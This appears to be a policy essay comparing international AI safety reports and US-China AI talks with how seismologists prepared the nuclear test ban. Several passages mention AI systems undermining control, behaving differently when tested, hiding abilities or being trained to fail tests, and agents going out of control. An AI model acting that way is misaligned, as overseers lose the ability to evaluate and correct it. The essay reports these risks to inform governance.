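Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated someone for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The abstract of the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), lists 29, and the missing country is the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reason is unclear. It may have disliked the text or simply been leaving international bodies, as it had left the IPCC a month earlier.

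A government that "backs" the report does little more than nominate an adviser. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so China's staying on the list of backers does not mean it endorsed the passage on loss of control.

American experts are also better represented than Chinese experts. Several American academics were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and the 18 companies that reviewed it included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese company. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua were also senior advisers, and one member of the writing group worked for Concordia AI in Beijing. The Chinese government supported the report even though few people in China had helped to write it, and the American government would not support it.

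### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has asked scientists the easier question of what they should study next. Its conferences in April 2025 and May 2026 each produced a list of priorities for safety research.

The 2025 list had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth, "societal resilience", because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This part covers work such as patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also gave more attention to open-weight models, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that behave differently when tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access its task needs and making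 sure people can interrupt it.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 report, including Liu Bo and Hu Naying of CAICT. Others came from UK AISI, the EU's AI Office, the Japanese and South Korean institutes, and Shanghai AI Lab. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also took part. No contributors are listed from a US government body. The contributor with the closest link to the US government is Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on its risk framework and has since moved to the Brookings Institution.

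CAICT's staff have worked on a technical document with people from several of the Network's institutes. The document does not bind their employers, and agreement was easier than usual because its subject was the need for more research, which few researchers oppose.

The more useful part covers "areas of mutual interest", the research and information that competitors can share at little risk to themselves. The contributors compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety. Their examples include some verification methods, risk management standards, some risk evaluations and the thresholds at which action is needed. They also want research on hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets.

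The contributors rely for much of this on Bucknall and colleagues, who were more cautious about evaluations. Thresholds are the most ambitious item, because the Network's members have none in common and the United States now sets one of its own in secret. The contributors agreed only that sharing thresholds could be in everyone's interest. They did not propose a figure, and they say that clear red lines for loss of control still need to be defined.

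### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The resolution called for 40 members, with no more than two from any one country or employer. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates.

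The consensus broke down when the Assembly voted on appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

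China voted for the panel, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, which in practice means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and computing power to use AI. Britain's delegate urged the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

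Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. The British member, Sonia Livingstone, is an expert on children's rights online. None of these five works for UK AISI, the US centre or CAICT, so the institutes have a smaller role on this panel than in Bengio's other report or in Singapore.

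An Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had proposed a model closer to the IPCC's, in which a council of 40 states would revise the text and approve it by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly gave states no such power, and the panel's members, who serve as individuals, decide the content themselves.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first output, came out on 1 July 2026. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It covers subjects including jobs, child safety, languages that AI handles badly, and the concentration of computing power. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

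The UN panel warns that there are no reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI under control, no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. This warning is closer to the American idea of a control incident than to the definition in the International AI Safety Report, because it starts with agents disobeying instructions today. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, oversaw both framings of the danger within five months. Officials may find the UN framing easier to use because they can count violations of instructions, but not hypothetical catastrophes.

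The panel presented its report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments were the only group whose written submissions ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. This exclusion makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but it also leaves out some of the uses they fear most.

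### What scientists sign without governments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety can meet without a mandate. At their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants signed a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. It called on developers to give assurance that their systems are safe, on the world to commit to verifiable red lines, and on funders to invest in AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed, lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Xue Lan among the other signatories.

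Some signatories did have ties to government. Fu Ying, the former vice minister who promotes CnAISDA, also signed, as did researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. But no instructions to them have been made public, and no institute had to defend the text afterwards.

The signatories declared that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. Seven months later, the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, described similar laboratory results as early signs, at levels too low to cause a loss of control. The two descriptions are compatible, but the signatories' wording sounds like a reason to act, while the report's suggests continued monitoring.

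| Text | Who settles the wording | Chinese participation | US government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | The chair and writers | A government nominee and two senior advisers | Declined to sign | Evidence, without recommendations |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | The organisers, after comments from participants | CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and companies | Not listed | Research priorities |
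| UN preliminary report, 2026 | The panel's 40 members | Two members; China voted for the panel | Voted against the panel | Evidence, without recommendations |
| Shanghai Consensus, 2025 | The signatories | Scientists and a former vice minister | None | A call for red lines |

### Who cites the reports

The clearest Chinese example is an essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign policy think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. CICIR published it on 13 May 2026, the day President Trump began his visit to China. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, CICIR cited the International AI Safety Report for the claims that AI capabilities are advancing fast and that managing the risks has become a global issue.

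CICIR also warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective response. Concordia AI does not attribute these points to the report. CICIR may have used Bengio's findings mainly to support an argument about great powers that it wanted to make anyway. Even so, CICIR wanted to persuade Chinese officials and evidently expected them to respect the report.

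Other Chinese evidence is weaker. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed dialogue in which participants said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. The summary does not name the law, and the tests China requires before a chatbot's release deal mostly with content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Bengio's team had called the likelihood uncertain and the possible harm extreme, so the think tank gave likelihood much more weight than severity.

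A centre at Fudan University in China was also selective in what it emphasised when it reviewed the UN report in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The reviewers praised the report's attention to developing countries and its recognition of Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They mentioned loss of control once, in a list of problems with agents. They also pointed out that the panel's donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American-founded charity.

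The best-documented use in the United States is in a state law, California's SB 53, which requires developers of advanced AI to report serious incidents. According to the same closed dialogue, these provisions draw on the International AI Safety Report. The drafters must have used the interim or 2025 edition, because the law predates the second edition. This use goes further than CICIR's citation because companies now have a duty that rests partly on the report, although California cannot negotiate with the Chinese government.

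Interest in Washington has come from outside government. The think tank CSIS held a seminar on the second edition a week after its release. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, covered the seminar as evidence of the need for international coordination. Officials in Washington and Beijing could therefore read about the same findings, but there is no sign so far that the findings changed policy in either capital.

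### Is the science ready?

Critics of these assessments can fairly say that AI has no settled science to assess. The IPCC began with a physical theory that was already a century old, whereas AI researchers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may do well only for that reason.

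The usual defence of international scientific reports on AI risk is that governments will make decisions anyway and need to know which claims have evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures and governments that wait may act too late. The defence is convincing for cyber attacks, where testers in several countries have obtained similar numbers. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a report can explain why experts disagree but can't tell a minister how likely it is. For that risk, a report is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

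Reports on AI also go out of date quickly. The second edition used evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By July 2026, the Singapore Consensus was reporting that new models had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. CICIR had to add its own example of a dangerous model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because the second edition was finished before that model existed.

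Bengio's team published two short updates between the editions, and the UN panel plans briefs on single subjects between its annual reports. These help keep the findings current, though a quick update leaves nominees less time to object. The reports' definitions should also stay useful longer than their numbers. The three conditions for loss of control apply equally to a model released this month and one from 2025, even if assessments of whether models meet them have changed.

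The most important objection for agreement between rivals is that a small circle of people writes all these texts, so their agreement does not amount to four independent confirmations. Bengio and Yao both sat on Singapore's steering committee and signed the Shanghai Consensus. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, on which Yao advised, and co-chairs the UN panel. Several writers worked on both the safety report and the Singapore Consensus, and three of the UN panel's 40 members had been advisers or nominees for the safety report. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

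The group of experts is broader than its leadership suggests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" and doubt many predictions of catastrophe, both worked on the 2026 safety report. Most of the UN panel's members did not. In Haas's theory, expert communities work through overlap, so the overlap that does exist helps the experts bring governments together, though it is a weakness when judging whether they are right.

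The advantage depends on people whom both governments trust, and the safety report has an obvious gap here. It could ask Chinese companies and CAICT's testers to review the chapter on loss of control, as it already asks American companies. The original rules let nominees put their disagreements on record, so the report could print a Chinese objection to the definition, which would show American officials exactly what the two sides disagreed about.

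## How seismologists prepared the nuclear test ban

Seismologists had a narrower question than the scientists who write about AI risk. They had to determine whether instruments could detect an underground nuclear explosion that another country wanted to hide. American and Soviet experts first met on this question in 1958 and agreed within two months, but their agreement had broken down by the following January because of new data. From 1976, a larger group of experts worked on a monitoring system for twenty years, whether or not their governments were negotiating a ban. Governments included such a system in a treaty in 1996.

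### Geneva, 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had turned many people against nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The United States would not sign a ban without a way to detect violations. The Soviet Union wanted to agree on a ban first and suspected that foreign inspectors would spy. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts study detection before diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but accepted the proposal in May.

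The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, which faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, Scoville says that the Soviets had apparently written the papers their three allies presented.

The American experts were Robert Bacher, Ernest Lawrence and their leader, the physicist James Fisk. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes Fisk as neutral on a ban, Bacher as a moderate supporter and Lawrence as an opponent. The State Department sent only three junior observers. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test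 ban treaty), think the delegations differed because Washington wanted to know whether anyone could police a ban, while Moscow saw the talks as a formality before one.

The agenda covered only how to detect explosions and what network that would require. The Soviets spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, which Scoville thought they needed to get instructions, and afterwards dropped the demand.

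Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations first moves down. The experts decided that at least five stations had to record this first movement clearly. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield, or explosive force, was 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT), compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

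The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. The Soviets thought that about 100 control posts would be enough to identify a one-kiloton explosion, while two American physicists calculated that this would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested raising the minimum to five kilotons. The conference adopted his plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and between 15 and 20 posts would be on Soviet territory.

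The experts expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes equal in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 unexplained events a year by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts estimated that a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The Western experts wanted one after every unexplained event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

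Evidence changed some positions. When the Soviets presented theoretical figures for how far away instruments could detect an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations from real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western draft almost unchanged. Some Western delegates who had suspected the Soviets of planning to test in secret changed their minds, partly because the Soviets kept asking for a more sensitive network than the West did.

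But the Soviet delegation also made concessions that scientists could not have made on their own authority. It accepted foreign observers on flights over Soviet territory, but only after several weeks, apparently because it was waiting for orders. The Soviet government wanted a ban and was willing to make concessions to get an agreed report, so the conference is only modest evidence that experts can persuade a reluctant government.

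### New data and the "big hole"

The United States carried out more underground tests that October, just before diplomatic talks began. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the agreed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like five-kiloton explosions, whereas the experts in Geneva had estimated 20 to 100.

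American seismologists had concluded from the new tests that an explosion of a given size produced weaker waves than they had thought. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so each explosion would be hidden among many more earthquakes of similar strength.

Scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, soon suggested a way to cheat. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. By this estimate, a bomb 20 times as powerful as Hiroshima's would look like a one-kiloton explosion. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time working out how to break it.

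The experts met again in November and December 1959 and argued about almost everything. The Soviets rejected the new American data because the seismographs did not exactly match the 1958 specifications, and the Americans replied that no existing instrument matched them.

The most important dispute was about how to convert a seismic reading into an explosive yield. In the two sides' formulas, *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

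American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge for small explosions. At one kiloton, the American magnitude is 3.65 and the Soviet one is 4.2. The Americans therefore estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The difference arose partly because the Soviets left out readings taken 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Americans used all the readings. Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet objection to using those readings more substantial than the one about seismographs.

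The experts could not agree on a joint conclusion, so they attached three annexes with the Soviet, British and American views.

### Experts under instruction

Barth, who studied the verbatim records, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The American physicists Albert Latter of RAND and Hans Bethe both defended the cavity theory, although Latter opposed a test ban and Bethe supported one. No Soviet scientist defended the theory at first, but the Soviets eventually admitted that it was theoretically valid.

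Barth found no sign in the American instructions that the government had told its experts what to say, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. But the governments had sent the Americans to revise the 1958 estimates and Fedorov to defend them. There were so few explosions to study that an honest scientist could find a reasonable argument for either task. A government can therefore get the expert advice it wants by choosing the question, without asking anyone to lie.

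Later data supported the Soviet view of earthquakes. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Chemical tests in 1960 confirmed the American claim that a cavity would muffle an explosion, though the effect was smaller than 300-fold. But such cavities were hard to dig. One American project had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting on a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons.

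In early 1960 the American and Soviet governments were prepared to ban underground explosions above magnitude 4.75, but neither understood what yields this would allow. American experts thought the threshold meant about 20 kilotons. It actually meant about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the site the Soviets later used in Kazakhstan, where the same yield produces a stronger signal. The limit would have looked equal but held Soviet tests to about a quarter of the American yield.

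### A ban that left out underground tests

The negotiators never agreed on inspections. The United States first asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later lowered its demand to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev offered two or three. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting on arms control, suggested sealed automatic seismic stations as a compromise. Both governments took up the idea, but the Americans wanted at least seven stations in the Soviet Union and the Soviets would accept only three.

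In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no international monitoring, because each country could detect such tests with its own equipment. During the final talks in Moscow, the Americans tried to arrange for the only seismologist in their delegation, Frank Press, to meet Soviet colleagues, but heard that all the Soviet seismologists were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

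The dispute led the US Defense Department to increase funding for seismology research more than thirtyfold and pay for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a complete ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But countries did not agree to such a ban for decades, and they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the meantime. America's military chiefs had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that underground testing continued, so better monitoring alone was never likely to bring about a complete ban.

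### Did American experts teach the Soviets arms control?

Adler makes a larger claim for experts in a related case, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the superpowers' defences against each other's missiles. In the late 1950s American economists and physicists developed the idea that nuclear rivals could make each other safer. War was most likely if either side thought it could gain by striking first. A country with good missile defences might think so, because it could hope to shoot down whatever missiles the enemy had left after the attack. Both sides would therefore be safer if neither could defend itself well against missiles.

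Most generals found this idea odd. According to Adler, American experts first worked it out among themselves, then the US government chose it as a basis for negotiation, and later it reached the Soviet Union and became part of the treaty. Some of these experts had also worked on the test ban. Fisk, Bacher and Bethe belonged to the science committee that Eisenhower set up in 1957. American and Soviet scientists met at Pugwash.

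The order of events partly supports Adler. When President Johnson and his defence secretary urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences in June 1967, Kosygin answered that defences saved lives. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

The main objection is that the balance of power had also changed. In 1967 the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, but by 1972 the Soviets had caught up. A country that is behind has good reason to keep its defences, and can more safely limit them once it catches up. The Soviets may also have feared an expensive race in missile defence against better American technology. If so, they could have decided to limit defences just by counting missiles and comparing budgets, and American theory would have made little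 difference.

Adler rejects explanations based only on the distribution of power, but parity explains the timing better than his account does, since the ideas had been available for a decade before the Soviets accepted them. His account better explains why the two governments saw limits on *defence* as a way to prevent war, which is not obvious from a count of missiles. The experts probably designed a deal that parity had made acceptable. Power also seems to have affected how long the deal lasted, since the United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

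### The Group of Scientific Experts

Work on a complete test ban continued at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After a meeting of experts there in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Console (2025), an Italian member of the group that followed, writes in the history *The GSE Story* that they wanted a permanent body with a clear mandate from governments. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), Sweden proposed one to make at least partial progress while the politics was difficult.

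The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its task was to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way to send the data, and centres to process them. It did not have to say whether a ban was desirable or how much cheating would be tolerable. The United States attended the first session that August, the Soviet Union joined within a year, and a Chinese expert was taking part by 1986.

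The Group distinguished two kinds of data. Level I data summarised each signal with measurements such as its arrival time and strength. Level II data were the full recordings, which another laboratory could analyse for itself. At first the experts exchanged only Level I data, partly because they had to send data by telex over the world's weather network.

They held three large tests:

| Test | What the experts exchanged | Scale |
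|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I summaries | First regular use of the weather network for this purpose |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings | Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data for a prototype international centre near Washington | More than 50 countries; 99,212 events in the centre's reviewed bulletins |

After the first test, the Group told the Conference on Disarmament that practical trials had provided new technical information. The experts worked mainly with natural earthquakes, so a government could take part without revealing anything about its bombs. Politics still affected the pace. In August 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and the Group agreed the next year to test this on a large scale. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and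 China were among those who presented national research for that stage, according to the Group's report to the Conference.

The Group's members had regular contact, which Cross considers important for an expert community. Some attended for twenty years, and one American, Donald Springer, invited everyone to a reception at his hotel at each session. Console is fond of the Group, but two facts support his view that its work lasted. The treaty organisation in Vienna took over the prototype centre's software, and many of the Group's members later worked for the organisation or represented their countries there.

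### American instruments in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC thereby put American instruments next to a Soviet test site, which the Group could not do.

Cochran, who negotiated the agreement, reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. By his account, the first station opened on 9 July, and all three in Kazakhstan were running by the end of August, about 200 kilometres from the test site. American and Soviet seismologists operated them together.

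Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in July 1985. When they resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government insisted on switching off the stations around the time of each test. Delays in restarting the stations kept them off about half the time at first, but they still recorded American tests in Nevada. Seismic waves lose the same amount of strength in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, and the US government knew the size of its own explosions. Scientists could therefore use the recordings to work out how to correct estimates of the size of Soviet explosions.

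The Reagan administration had accused the Soviets of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Anyone who assumed that Kazakh rock carried seismic waves the same way as Nevada rock would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions. Cochran reported that the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

The Natural Resources Defense Council's (NRDC) *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project's purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a ban, so the project was not neutral. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he suspected the Soviets had motives "other than just scientific", but that he could still do valuable experiments. Because both teams ran the instruments, other seismologists could check the recordings whatever they thought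 of NRDC.

Both governments limited what the scientists could do. The Reagan administration let Soviet seismologists stay only seven days, and would not let them visit the American stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring yield. CORRTEX uses a cable buried near the bomb to measure the speed of the shock wave. The Soviet government refused these terms. An independent group could start the work but needed officials on both sides to finish it.

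### From the joint experiment to the treaty

The American and Soviet governments took over the idea in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side used both a cable close to the bomb and seismic readings, so they could compare the two methods on the same explosion. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and ratified it.

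van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a test ban had misused technical arguments during these negotiations. Every method has some uncertainty, and the opponents presented it as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. The joint experiment made that harder to argue, but the change in Soviet policy under Gorbachev had made the experiment possible.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion and provides for 321 monitoring stations. Of these, 170 are seismic, about as many as Penney had proposed in 1958. The others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismic research institute, gave the Group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most advanced of these methods, although one of NORSAR's own scientists had been the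 Group's secretary. The network also has civilian uses. The National Science Foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996) notes that it includes stations from the foundation's own earthquake network.

The treaty has still not entered into force, because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Of these nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it.

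Although the treaty is not in force, its monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. The United States, Russia and China had all stopped nuclear test explosions by the end of 1996, though they had not accepted a shared legal duty to do so.

### What AI evaluation has and lacks

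| What helped seismologists | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| An explosion sends a signal across borders | No equivalent: testers need the model, or permission to use it |
| They could estimate one quantity, the yield in kilotons | Many scores, with no agreed way to convert them into harm |
| Treaties set a threshold of 150 kilotons and later zero | No common threshold, and the American one is secret |
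| Both sides could inspect instruments and recordings | Partly: public tests and software exist, but many important tests are private or classified |
| Earthquakes provided harmless practice every day | Partly: public questions and open-weight models serve for some subjects |
| Rock changes little in a human lifetime | Developers release new models every few months, and a model may behave differently when it notices a test |

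An underground nuclear explosion shakes seismographs thousands of kilometres away with or without the testing country's consent, but a company can train a dangerous model and run it on its own computers without giving foreign testers anything to measure. This is the most serious gap in the comparison. Open-weight models are a partial exception, but to test the strongest American models, a Chinese institute would need the kind of permission that the Soviet Academy obtained for NRDC.

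Both sides can check AI evaluation tools such as ExploitBench and Inspect, which are public, and Shanghai AI Lab already uses Inspect. A benchmark score is much like the seismologists' Level I summary, and the evaluation logs are like a full recording. The Japanese institute found out why GLM-5.3 had scored so badly only because it read the logs, so laboratories that exchanged only scores could repeat the quarrel of 1959.

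It will be harder to infer danger from an AI model's test score. Seismologists took about thirty years to learn that magnitude 4.75 meant different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and they had explosions of known size to check against. A score of 50% on ExploitBench may likewise indicate different levels of danger depending on whether the model has good safeguards and whether its user is a criminal or a skilled intelligence service, and nobody can cause a catastrophe to calibrate the scores. Calibration is easier for cyber attacks than for loss of control, because testers can build a realistic network and see whether the model breaks in.

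Evasion is a problem for both nuclear test bans and AI safety agreements. To muffle an underground nuclear test, the Soviet Union would have needed to dig an enormous hole in secret. An AI developer could hide a model's ability by training it to fail a known test, and a model might hide an ability without being told to.

AI testers could still practise on harmless material, as the Group did. If rival institutes regularly ran joint public tests, they would have a working method ready if their governments later agreed on a limit. They would have to move faster than the seismologists, who took fifteen years to get from their first session to a global test with full recordings.

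## The official US-China talks on AI

Diplomats and trade officials have gone first in the US-China talks on AI, whereas in 1958 American and Soviet experts met before the diplomats negotiated. The US and Chinese governments held an official meeting on AI under President Biden and another under President Trump. The people publicly named as leading these meetings were diplomats, White House staff, and finance and trade officials.

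### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. China's delegation came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which handles relations with the United States. The Chinese delegates would probably have had to refer any detailed point about testing models to another ministry.

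That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. That is possible, since the talks came first, but the idea could also have come from officials who worked on nuclear weapons. The limit was easy to accept because neither government had to test a model or give up anything it was known to want.

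The Geneva channel did not continue under the new president, perhaps mainly because it was a Biden initiative. Asia Society instead blames its staffing, since neither side had sent people with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. This explanation seems to overstate how much technical staff could have protected the talks. The US AI Safety Institute had plenty of technical staff, and the new administration still changed the institute's name and mandate.

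### Beijing and New York, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government had issued no matching statement by June. But according to Concordia AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

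Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after 18. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York, as Caixin (2026) reported in *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话*. The meeting was the eighth round of their trade consultations. He Lifeng and Bessent led the discussion of AI themselves, according to CCTV News, China's state broadcaster. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as promising to follow up through the same trade channel.

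AI shared the agenda with tariffs and rare earths, and the organisers had planned only a few hours of talks. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, summarised an Axios report in which a senior American official said it made sense for the Treasury to be in charge because Bessent and Greer ran policy on China. The Treasury therefore got the AI talks largely because of its role in China policy, rather than its knowledge of AI.

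Bessent also expected to discuss both open-weight models, where scrutiny would fall mainly on Chinese companies, and closed-weight models, where it would fall mainly on American ones. By then both governments had rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had warned against spreading panic.

After the meeting Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported the interview in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, which he now said included out-of-control AI agents as well as non-state actors. He also discussed an attack by such agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open AI tools, and blamed OpenAI's management for it.

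Haas expected leaders to turn to specialists after a shock like this. The attack may well have broadened Bessent's view of the danger, but there is no public sign that testers at CAISI shaped what he said about it.

### One agreement in two wordings

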